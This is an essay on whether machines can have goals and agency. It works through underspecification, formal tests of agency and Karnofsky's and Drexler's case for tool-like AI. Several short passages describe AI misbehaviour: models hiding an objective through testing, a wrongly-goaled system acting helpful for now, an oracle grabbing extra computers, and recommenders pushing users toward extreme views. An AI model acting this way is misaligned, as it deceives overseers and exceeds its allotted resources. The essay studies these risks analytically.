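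The argument depends on the machine being fast and its actions being hard to undo. If the filter moves messages to a junk folder, the staff can put them back on Monday. A checkers program can play a terrible game without hurting anyone. Designers can also slow a machine down or make it wait for approval, though they then lose some of the speed they built it for.

Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves was a weaker argument. He argued that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. Slaves never obeyed completely because they had interests of their own. The comparison holds only if machines also have such interests, which Samuel denied.

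In the *U.S. News & World Report* interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the danger from computers was essentially "intellectual laziness". He thought some people were so taken in by the word "machine" that they did not ask what machines could and could not do.

### How many rules fit the same examples

Turing and Wiener argued that makers fail to foresee what a machine will do because they have too little time or patience to work it out. A more recent argument is that the examples a system learns from don't by themselves determine what it will do, however long anyone studies them. This problem is called underspecification, and in a small case the possibilities that the examples leave open can be counted.

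Suppose a spam filter uses only the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about each message, such as whether the sender is in the address book and whether there is an attachment. The answers can combine in 2^10, or 1,024, ways. A complete rule labels each combination "spam" or "not spam", so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

The office staff now label 1,000 of the 1,024 combinations, which is far better coverage than any real project gets. The labels eliminate nearly all the rules. But 24 combinations have no label, and a rule can classify each of them either way and still match every training example. That leaves 2^24 rules, or 16,777,216. For any one of the 24 combinations, exactly half of these rules give "spam" and half give "not spam", so the labels provide no guidance about it unless somebody adds an assumption.

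Turing had anticipated both points. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and thought there was probably "a very large number of satisfactory solutions". He also noted that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A thousand yes-or-no labels therefore supply at most 1,000 of the 1,024 answers needed to specify the complete rule.

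The assumptions that fill the gap come from the design of the learning system. Two programs might both store the labelled combinations in a table, and so be right about all 1,000 examples, but treat new combinations differently. One might answer "not spam" to every new combination, while the other might look at the stored combinations that differ from the new one in a single answer and call the message spam if most of them are. A filter that uses a simple weighted sum has a different restriction, since no choice of weights can express a rule such as "spam if exactly one of these two answers is yes".

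If all combinations are equally common, any rule that fits the labels will be right at least 97.7 per cent of the time. But spammers can change their habits so that most of their mail falls among the 24 unlabelled combinations. The number of unlabelled combinations also grows very fast with the number of questions. With twenty questions there are 1,048,576 combinations, and 1,000 labels cover less than 0.1 per cent of them.

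Learned systems nevertheless often do well on new inputs, so their designs must favour rules that suit the world. Minsky cited a result by Claude Shannon that may help explain why this is possible. The average yes-or-no function of n inputs needs a circuit with about 2^n switches, or about a thousand for ten inputs. Minsky observed that useful machines usually need fewer, presumably because people build them by combining functions that have already proved useful. The rules we care about tend to be simpler than most possible rules, which are close to random lists of answers.

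Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this idea on neural networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using yes-or-no functions of seven inputs. The networks had a strong bias towards simple functions before training. When the researchers weakened that bias by changing the spread of the random starting weights, the networks generalised worse on simple targets. The networks were small and the problems artificial, but the experiments provide unusually good evidence about why a network learns one rule rather than another that also fits the data, because the researchers could vary the network's design separately from the labels.

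An older paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), made underspecification a standard topic. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets things like the starting weights. The models in a group scored almost the same on ordinary test data but differed much more on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or images of the eye from a type of camera missing from the training data. These models are now old, but the counting argument doesn't depend on them.

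Samuel could reply that people wrote the learning procedure, so whatever it adds to the labels also comes from people. This is correct as a statement about causes. The program, the data and the seed together fix the result. But nobody looked at the 16.8 million rules and picked one, and a person who types in 7 instead of 8 as the seed is not expressing an opinion about emails. It is reasonable to say that the makers caused the filter's answers on the 24 combinations. It is much less natural to say that those answers were their intentions, or that the machine derived them from their intentions, which is what Samuel's view requires. (When the open question is what a system will pursue, the result can be goal misgeneralisation.)

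### Whether people are in the same position

Turing's remark about teaching and Simon's about programming share what philosophers would call a parity argument. On Simon's account, people can think and create because of a program that biology gives them and the changes their surroundings make to it after birth. Nobody chooses their genes or first teachers, yet we do not conclude that people originate nothing. So we cannot conclude that a machine originates nothing just because its abilities come from a program and training.

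This works well as a reply to Lovelace. People and machines both got their abilities from somewhere else, so anyone who rejects the reply has to name some difference between them. It may be possible to name one, such as consciousness, but the objection would then no longer depend on the original argument about programming.

Samuel's position is harder to challenge, because he anticipated the comparison and replied that his opponents must either believe in magic or accept that the human will is an illusion. Compatibilists reject both options, because they think a person has a will if her actions come from her own reasons in the right way, whatever caused her to have those reasons.

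Samuel could have given a better reply, which is that evolution had no purpose in mind for a child, whereas he wrote a definite purpose into his checkers program by hand. This reply depends on someone else having deliberately set the machine's aims. The difference is real, but it may not be enough. Parents sometimes decide before a girl is born that she will be a violinist, and arrange her education accordingly. If she grows up to love the violin and to have reasons for playing it, most people would say that the ambition is now hers. They would be less sure if she were unable to question it. So whether someone set an aim deliberately seems to matter less than what its owner can now do with it, and Samuel's program could only pursue its aim.

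The compatibilist reply therefore only rebuts one argument that no machine could have a will. It gives no reason to think that any particular machine has one. A compatibilist would find that the toy spam filter has no reasons for its actions. To conclude that a system has a will, she would need evidence about how it works now, and neither its origins nor its ability to surprise people provides that.

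### Why an unforeseen output may not be a decision

Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that shows the difference between being unpredictable and deciding. It used only 1,000 units of storage. When someone typed in a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried.

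Turing used the program to argue that we can fail to find the laws behind a behaviour even when they exist. An observer cannot foresee the program's output, yet nobody would call that output a decision. The program turns one number into another. As far as Turing's description goes, it doesn't compare options or prefer one reply to another, so it does not decide even in the weak sense.

Adding randomness to a machine doesn't make it able to decide. Turing noted that people sometimes credit a computer with free will if its instructions include the equivalent of throwing a die, though he would not use the phrase himself. An observer usually can't tell such a machine from one that bases its choices on the digits of pi, which are fixed. If the die made the difference, one machine could decide while another that behaved the same way did not, and it would decide only because of a device that has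 no reasons for its results.

Decisions can also be entirely predictable. A man who has known his sister for forty years may be certain that she will refuse a bribe. When she refuses it, the decision is still hers, and he could predict it because he knew her reasons.

The same applies to the filter's verdicts on the 24 unlabelled combinations. One of these verdicts may surprise everybody in the office, but it is a decision in the weak sense, just as the verdicts on the 1,000 combinations whose answers everyone knows are. To make a decision in the strong sense, the filter would need reasons or goals of its own, and whether it has any doesn't depend on how many other rules would have fitted the labels.

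## What would make a machine an agent

To find out whether a machine has goals of its own, we need to know what having a goal requires. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. Many of the definitions in AI are lists of properties. Foster, for instance, describes agentic systems as ones that persist over long periods, decide when to act, pursue goals, and work in open environments with people and other software. This describes current products fairly well, but "pursue goals" is the part that most needs explaining.

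On one account, a system has a goal if we can predict it better by supposing that it does. On another, a system has a goal when it would act differently if its actions had different results. Neither condition is enough on a stricter account, which requires the goal to come from the system's own organisation. These accounts disagree about whether even a thermostat has a goal.

### Dennett's intentional stance

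The philosopher Daniel Dennett described several ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, we ask how it was designed to work. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. A chess player adopts the intentional stance when she expects her computer opponent to capture her undefended queen. She could in principle predict the same move from the voltages in the computer's circuits, but that would take far longer than the game.

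On Dennett's account, we are justified in saying that a system has goals when this helps us predict its behaviour, even if we find no goal written down inside it. On this view, agency is a matter of degree, and some very simple machines have a little of it.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a falling stone and a thermostat. Newton's laws are the simpler way to predict the stone's path, because if we said that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

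Their other example is a neural network in AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while a goal-based description is just "it wants to win at Go". So a system can be a strong candidate for the intentional stance even if it only reacts to the current position.

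### Weighing a goal against a mechanism

Orseau and his colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it directly, by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. The observer begins by giving the two kinds of description equal odds, then watches the system and works through three steps:

1. For each device rule under consideration, find the probability that it would have produced the observed actions. Average these probabilities, giving more weight to rules that seemed more plausible at the start. Call the result D.
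2. For each goal under consideration, work out the best actions at every step. Find the probability of the observed actions if the system usually takes a best action and sometimes slips. Average over the goals and call the result G.
3. Apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

They tried this on a yellow triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in the cell ahead (six possibilities) and to its own last move (four). That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible fixed rules. An agent had one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

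When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, G was about 0.000012 and D about 0.000000013. Both numbers are tiny because any exact sequence of moves is unlikely, but G is roughly 940 times larger, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 99.9 per cent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description fit better by a factor of more than 200 million. It also fit much better when the triangle followed the walls. A rule for turning whenever there is a wall in front explains that path without any goal, though an observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

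An agent does not have to pursue its goal efficiently. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the calculation still favoured an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. A hundred random moves gave a 92 per cent probability of a device, although neither description explained them well. A high probability of a device can therefore simply mean that the goals on the list explained the moves even less well.

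The list also matters in other ways. In one trial, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. For this same path, the device description was much better if the observer assumed that an agent never changes its goal, but the agent description was overwhelmingly better if the observer allowed for occasional changes.

Orseau and his colleagues accept this and call their definition relative. The probability depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. With unlimited computing power, an observer could describe any agent as a device that contains a planning program and a goal. This description is longer than the goal alone, but only by the length of the planning program, however complicated the behaviour becomes. So we call things agents partly because our computing power is limited.

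### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is instead of a choice between two labels. The measure is how much better we can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. It can see whether a piece of cheese is to the left or the right, each equally likely, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To test whether it is pursuing the cheese, we assign a utility (a number for how good an outcome is) of +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. We then need a model of how a mouse with that goal would behave at different levels of competence. For a single choice the model is:

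P(action) = e^(β × expected utility of the action) / (the sum of the same expression over all actions)

The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the model mouse picks at random, and as β grows it chooses the cheese more reliably. At each level of competence, the model is as random as it can be, so it adds no assumptions beyond the goal. We choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, because the formula then gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

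The last step compares this model with a random guess:

goal-directedness = average of [ln P(action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

The first part averages 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and a coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from it would score the same, because that is equally unlikely to be an accident.

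We can do the same calculation for the office spam filter, with correct sorting as the goal. If it sorts 95 per cent of both junk and legitimate mail correctly, it scores 0.49 per message, well above the mouse. The score measures only how well the goal predicts the filter's behaviour, not whether the filter cares about the mail or whether the goal is its own. Some readers will still see the filter's score as a flaw in the measure, but a filter that sorted mail no better than chance would be broken.

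The measure sensibly stays the same when all the utilities are doubled, and it is always zero for an outcome that the system cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a small simulated grid with a goal square, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the system towards the edge. A good policy's score fell from 2.4 to 0.2 as they increased its random exploration from a tenth of the time to half.

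In a second experiment on the grid, the researchers made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four along each of two edges, and found the best policy for each version. The score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies now do well and success is therefore weaker evidence that a policy is trying to reach the goal. When the program instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score hardly changed (34.3 and 35.4). The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its behaviour better. An observer who saw only the behaviour could reasonably have named a goal that nobody had written down.

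MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score has limits. Any system whose actions follow a fixed rule gets the maximum score if its "goal" is defined as performing those actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would tell us little. If we leave out the outcome a system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early move takes them to different parts of the grid.

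They also prove that if a system can affect next week's events only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's events. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait a week, but also can't tell from a high score whether the system wants tomorrow's state for its own sake.

### Whether the system would act differently

A rock that happens to fit a pipe can stop the water perfectly, but nobody thinks it is trying to. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example against the definition in *Agents and Devices*, which considers only what a system does and so might count the rock as an agent. They add that when a system has only one simple choice to make, its behaviour can be described so briefly that referring to a goal can't shorten the description.

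They instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. If a pipe blocked by a rock were wider, the rock would stay the same size and let the water through, so the rock is not an agent.

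Another example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it tries to go right, and 0.30 if it tries to go left. The experimenter then moves the cheese to the left for 90 per cent of trials and gives the mouse time to learn this. The mouse passes the test if it switches to going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.

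A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues have an algorithm that runs through all such experiments and produces a diagram of which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy. When these assumptions don't hold, the algorithm can fail, for example by merging a person and a robot with exactly the same goal into one agent.

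The thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

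They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by trial and error. Suppose a neural network has learned to steer a warehouse cart and its parameters no longer change. If a mechanic wires the steering backwards, the network still sends "left" when the shelf is on the right, and the cart hits the shelf. The frozen network is therefore not an agent. If the company retrains it with the new wiring, training adjusts the parameters until "left" and "right" are swapped, so the network and its training process together are an agent.

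This fits part of what Samuel said about his checkers program. In the thermostat's case, a group of people does the adapting, so it is natural to call the goal theirs. The cart is less straightforward, because the training procedure can adapt the network without anyone knowing what went wrong with the steering, though people still wrote the score that the procedure improves. Passing the test makes something an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent's goal is its own in the stricter sense that nobody gave it the goal.

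The test can also reveal influence that designers missed. A system that recommends articles might learn to push users towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions click more predictably. Some researchers proposed to avoid this by having the system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that this can fail if the model's makers fitted it to records of what users clicked. A change in how people react to recommendations would then change the model, and so what the system recommends. By their test, the system would be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

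The word "frozen" is ambiguous for language models, because a model's parameters may stay the same while the text it reads keeps growing. If a tool for archiving mail starts deleting it, the model may stop using the tool after reading an error message about the deletions. One tester could say that the model has adapted its policy. Another could define the policy as a fixed rule that maps everything the model has read to its next action, and say that only the input has changed.

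MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, raise this kind of problem. The causal test needs a distinction between ordinary events, such as where the mouse went this time, and the "mechanisms" behind them, such as its general rule for choosing. *Discovering Agents* leaves open what makes something a mechanism. We can draw the mouse example with or without mechanisms, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the drawing that includes them, though both drawings represent essentially the same situation. But the prediction score doesn't measure what happens when circumstances change, which the causal test does examine, so an assessor would do well to use both.

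### Where the goals come from

Neither approach so far requires a goal to originate in the system. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, do. They write about minimal forms of life, and set three conditions for genuine agency:

- Individuality: the system must define its own boundary as something separate from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system must be the active source of what it does, and not simply respond to pushes from outside.
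- Normativity: the system must regulate its activity by some norm, so that it can do better or worse by its own standard.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar is an easy case of an agent. It builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water. It moves itself, unlike a grain of sand in a current. Finding sugar is good for it whatever any observer thinks, because without food it will stop existing. Barandiaran and colleagues combine these conditions by defining an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates how it interacts with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so.

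This gives an unusual answer to Samuel's regress, in which every rule for choosing aims needs a higher rule from outside. The bacterium's norm of valuing sugar follows from what it needs to stay alive, and neither the bacterium nor anyone else chose it.

The spam filter fails all three conditions. The office decides which files make up the filter, it runs only when a message arrives, and sorting the mail badly does not in itself stop it from running. If the office deletes a bad filter, the office is the one applying the standard. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, so a machine could in principle qualify. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger comes a little closer, since it keeps itself running. But it doesn't make or repair its own parts, and a flat battery does it no lasting damage.

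The definition has trouble with a woman who starves herself to death for a political cause, because she is clearly an agent but acts against her own survival. Its defenders can reply that only a living, self-sustaining creature could have become committed to a cause. That may be true of people, but it doesn't explain why survival should be part of the definition. The definition also leaves out much of what worried Wiener, such as his machine for fighting nuclear wars, which could do its damage without having anything at stake.

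Later writers have tried to adapt the conditions to computers. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) combines them with other accounts into four conditions (interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity) and no longer lists individuality separately. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) presents a formal model in which changes at a higher level of description within the system start its actions, so an outside trigger alone does not determine them. It argues that the model meets all three original conditions, but concedes that it is not yet clear how a system could settle on "meaningful" goals internally. This is a large gap, since the account was mainly supposed to add goals that come from inside the system.

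*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) requires an agent to have persistent internal state and objectives that its environment doesn't fully specify. On this definition, a bacterium or a Venus flytrap has agency without having intelligence or consciousness. The paper suggests that an engineered system might need to learn through contact with the physical world, not only from fixed data, though such contact may not be enough to create an objective. According to the paper, a model with such an objective could hide it through changes of prompt and rounds of testing. But if the objective was a good one, people could also delegate work to the model with more confidence, because the objective would not change to match what each user seemed to want.

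The strictest position comes from debates about free will. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes the philosopher Helen Steward's view that agency, even in simple animals, cannot exist in a fully determined world. If she is right, a program whose every step is determined by the one before cannot be an agent, however it behaves. Compatibilists would reject this argument about programs for the same reason they reject it about people.

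In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) apply the question of origins to products that companies market as "coding agents" and "AI co-scientists". They want to establish where automation ends and agency begins, partly so that people can tell what there is to fear. They argue that true artificial agency needs internal structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning.

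Stephen Downes, a writer on learning and technology, quotes a distinction between "agentic" systems, which complete tasks through software tools and workflows organised from outside, and "agentive" systems, whose abilities come from their own internal organisation. The proposed agentive system would keep learning while in use, updating its parameters from experience. A language model that gets its task from each user's request and keeps the same parameters afterwards would therefore be agentic at most. It might still do the task extremely well, so the distinction is a poor guide to how much damage such a system could do, though it may help explain where the system's aims came from.

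### The lookup-table objection

The best-known objection to judging a machine by its behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In 1981 he imagined a machine whose makers had listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the way the current one has, and prints the next line. Up to that length, it could converse as well as a person. Block argued that it would still have no intelligence, because it only looks things up.

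His target was intelligence, but his objection also applies to agency, as a smaller example shows. Suppose a town has 10,000 road junctions. One route planner searches a map for the shortest route. Another looks up the next turn in a table with an entry for each of the roughly 100 million pairs of start and destination. Both give the same directions, so they would get the same score from MacDermott and colleagues, and anyone who saw only the directions would find the goal of taking the shortest route equally useful for predicting both planners.

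The causal test does better here. If the town closes a bridge and somebody records this on the map, the first planner finds a way round, while the second keeps sending people to the bridge. But Block could ask for a bigger table, with separate entries for every combination of open and closed roads. For 20,000 stretches of road there are 2^20,000 combinations, a number with 6,021 digits. That table would also pass the causal test, because the test still depends only on behaviour, though under changed conditions.

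One reply is that no such table could exist, because the universe has far too few atoms to store it. Block needed the table to be possible only in principle, so this doesn't refute him. But it does mean that when a real machine copes with a great many changes that nobody prepared it for, we have good evidence that it isn't using a table. Another reply is that somebody had to fill in the table. Kenton and colleagues can say that the agent is the table together with the people who compiled it, as they do with the thermostat. A follower of Dennett could accept the result and say that such a table would be an agent in the only sense that matters for prediction.

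A useful prediction does not establish that a system has reasons, so one might fairly object that the last reply does not support the strong sense of "decision."

 Dennett's followers would answer that there is nothing more to having reasons than this.

Anyone who isn't satisfied with that answer has to look inside the machine. MacDermott and colleagues think that methods for working out what a neural network computes might eventually identify its goals more reliably than behaviour can, but in 2024 they considered those methods too immature. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to look inside. A capable system with the wrong goal may behave helpfully because doing so serves that goal for now. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of which goal a system has, even if we are sure it has one.

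### Whether agency depends on the observer's frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent can only be answered relative to a chosen frame of reference. They divide the conditions in *Defining Agency* into four and argue that each depends on a choice.

The role of our choices is easiest to see in where we draw a system's boundary. When a man feels his way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of him or as part of his surroundings. An engineer can draw the line around a whole neural network or around its last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our description, as Kenton and colleagues had already said of their own test.

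Goals have the same problem. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees seems to have the goal of keeping it there, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Finally, a fixed policy adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if the policy itself must change.

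Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the police can still measure a car's speed because everybody involved cares about its speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues suggest, following Dennett, that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. The goal we gave the broken thermostat would do badly by that standard, since "it is stuck at 20 degrees" is simpler and predicts just as much. Kenton and colleagues add practical rules, such as using only variables we know how to measure and change.

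Barandiaran and colleagues could reply differently. A bacterium maintains its own membrane, so the system creates the boundary and the observer only has to find it. This reply works better for cells than for software, whose boundaries people usually choose. Abel and colleagues say their own argument is purely philosophical so far, and that a formal proof is still to come.

A poor choice of frame can lead to mistakes. Some learning systems have one part that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues show that if an analyst treats only the critic as an agent, the diagram shows no incentive for the system to influence the world. The incentive appears if the analyst models both parts as agents, or the whole system as one. For an office that wants to know what might happen to its mail, the sensible frame includes the language model,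 the software tools it calls and the loop that keeps it running.

### Three systems compared

The table applies these tests to three ordinary systems. Its verdicts follow from the definitions but do not appear in the source papers. The route planner searches a map and shows a driver the fastest route, much like the mapping program the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky used as his example of a tool. The chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and plays the best one it finds. The language model has an instruction from its user, a record of its work so far, and software tools for reading and sending mail.

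Some entries depend on details. The route planner can affect travel times only through drivers, so it scores zero for goal-directedness if they all ignore it. The language model's goal changes with its instructions, and MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction in the description of the goal for such systems.

| Test | Route planner | Chess engine | Language model that calls software tools |
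|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: does a goal explain the behaviour better than a mechanism? | Probably, though an observer who knows the search procedure has a mechanical description that is nearly as short | Yes, for almost any human observer | Often, if the observer allows for a new goal with each instruction |
| MacDermott and colleagues: how well does a goal predict the actions? | Very well for short travel times if drivers follow the route; not at all if nobody does | Very well for winning | Depends on the task and needs measuring; the model's own text is an uninformative target |
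| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Yes for changes that reach its map, such as a closed road; otherwise no | Not if its code fixes the rules of chess; yes together with programmers who would rewrite them | Sometimes, when the change shows up in what it reads; retraining would allow more |
| Barandiaran and colleagues: does it define and sustain itself, by its own norms? | No | No | No; engineers set its boundary and keep it running |
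| Xing and colleagues: do its abilities come from its own internal organisation? | No; it performs one kind of task for a user | No; it performs one kind of task | "Agentic" if an outside workflow directs it; "agentive" only with internal goals, identity and continued learning |

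## The case for building AI as a tool

A route planner is an agent under some of the tests but not others, and its makers did not have to settle that question to make it plan routes well. Some writers on AI safety think the same could be true of much more powerful systems. They see agency as a design choice and think engineers can build very capable machines without it.

### Karnofsky's argument from Google Maps

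Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. The institute studied the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at most kinds of thinking, and hoped to design one with "Friendly" goals. Karnofsky objected that the institute assumed an AGI would have goals, in a part of the critique that another writer reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

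His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. As he understood it, the program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. If he dislikes the route, he changes a setting and gets another. The program has no overall quantity to maximise, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive him.

On this account, a tool and an agent differ in one step. Both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows a person the action, its probable results, and other actions that score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose to build either one. Karnofsky thought they could do so for nearly all the software of the time. IBM's Watson gave its answers aloud on the quiz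 show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidates with their scores instead.

He had already sketched such a program for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the institute's worries seriously. Their correspondence, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), includes a few lines of pseudocode, which work as follows:

1. Read the user's request and turn it into a utility function, which gives any outcome a number for how well it meets the request.
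2. Take the next action from a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. Predict the outcome of that action from a fixed set of data.
4. Score the predicted outcome with the utility function.
5. If the score is the highest so far, store it along with the action. Return to step 2 until the list runs out.
6. Report the stored action.

Suppose someone driving home dislikes paying £1 in tolls as much as driving for two minutes. The motorway takes 25 minutes and costs £4, so it scores −25 − 8 = −33. The ring road takes 30 minutes and scores −30, so it replaces the motorway as the best route so far. The road through town takes 38 minutes and scores −38, so the ring road remains the best. The program reports the ring road and stops. To make it an agent, a programmer would replace the last line, which reports the route, with one that steers the car along it.

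Karnofsky wrote that in an AGI, step 1 would require only a human-level understanding of what the speaker wants. The reporting step would break the chosen action into parts and show predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Only the prediction function in step 3 would have to exceed the abilities of present people and computers. Tallinn replied that this function was what worried him. His worry is reasonable, because nearly all the machine's intelligence is in that one line, and the pseudocode doesn't describe how it works.

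Critics told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data to predict well, and that gathering data is a kind of acting. He replied that the tool takes its data as given and can recommend collecting more if that would help. Some expected an AGI to come from a program that rewrites itself. He answered that programmers could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. Others said that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He thought that anyone that reckless would also ignore research on Friendly goals, so the answer was security measures to stop such people.

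Karnofsky did not think a tool would be safe in everyone's hands. He told Tallinn that his imagined program would be an "enormously dangerous entity", since it would help its users get whatever they wanted, including control of the world. Tallinn added that a short loop could turn the program into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next action and carrying that action out. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably true. He argued that the danger would then come from what people chose to do with the program.

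For Karnofsky, whether a machine is an agent depends on whether its program contains an instruction to bring something about. He grants that anyone can fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, "as to any set of actions". Orseau and MacDermott measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, so they could find a goal in Google Maps without contradicting him.

This is easy to check when a programmer has written the calculation and the execution as separate steps. It is harder with a learned policy that goes straight from observation to action, like the Go-playing network in AlphaGo. Its makers can show the move to a person instead of playing it, but they have no predicted outcomes to show with it, so the person has much less information for judging the move. Karnofsky said he was not highly confident that intelligence always involves listing and scoring actions before taking one.

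### Tools and oracles

Writers on AI safety already used the word "oracle" for a machine that only answers questions. Karnofsky thought they had two designs in mind, both different from his tool, which has no goals of its own and no wish to help. In one, the machine has dangerous goals of its own, and people keep it locked in a "box" that lets out only its answers. In the other, its makers give it a utility function that leaves it "wishing" to answer helpfully. He thought this would probably be as hard to design as Friendliness.

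The difference shows when a question is hard. Tallinn asked what an oracle would do with an unsolved problem in mathematics, such as whether P equals NP. If the oracle's goal is to have the question answered, it has a reason to get more computers from anywhere it can, since they would help. Karnofsky's program would run through its list on the hardware it has and report the best entry, which might be useless.

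The distinction was less settled than the 2012 critique suggests. A year earlier, Karnofsky had told Tallinn he thought of his program as "a form of Oracle". Tallinn objected that a system which looks for the answer most likely to be true is already maximising something. He was right, but maximising over a list of answers is different from maximising over everything one could do to the world. A route planner minimises travel time over the roads on its map, but that doesn't mean it would try to get a new road built. The hard part is making sure that a very capable learned system chooses only from the list.

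### Drexler's services

Google Maps only plans routes, but K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that a machine could do almost anything without being an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he expects broad capability to come from a large collection of AI services. Each does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with bounded resources and time. The collection can be general even if no single service is, because some services develop new ones.

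Suppose a hospital buys a new kind of scanner and needs software to read the images. One service prepares the training data, another proposes designs for a neural network, a third trains it and a fourth looks for errors. Their work ends when they deliver the software, and none of them needs a plan for the hospital's future.

Drexler gives a similar account of self-improvement. AI researchers already use AI for parts of their work, and they could automate more and more of it. AI would then improve faster and faster without any single system rewriting itself in pursuit of a goal.

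He accepts that agents are possible and that services could include building them, but he thinks we can do without a single, unified system that pursues open-ended goals in the world. This is a looser standard than Karnofsky's. Karnofsky would call a service that books an operating theatre an agent because it carries out an action, but its task is narrow and it stops when the booking is made.

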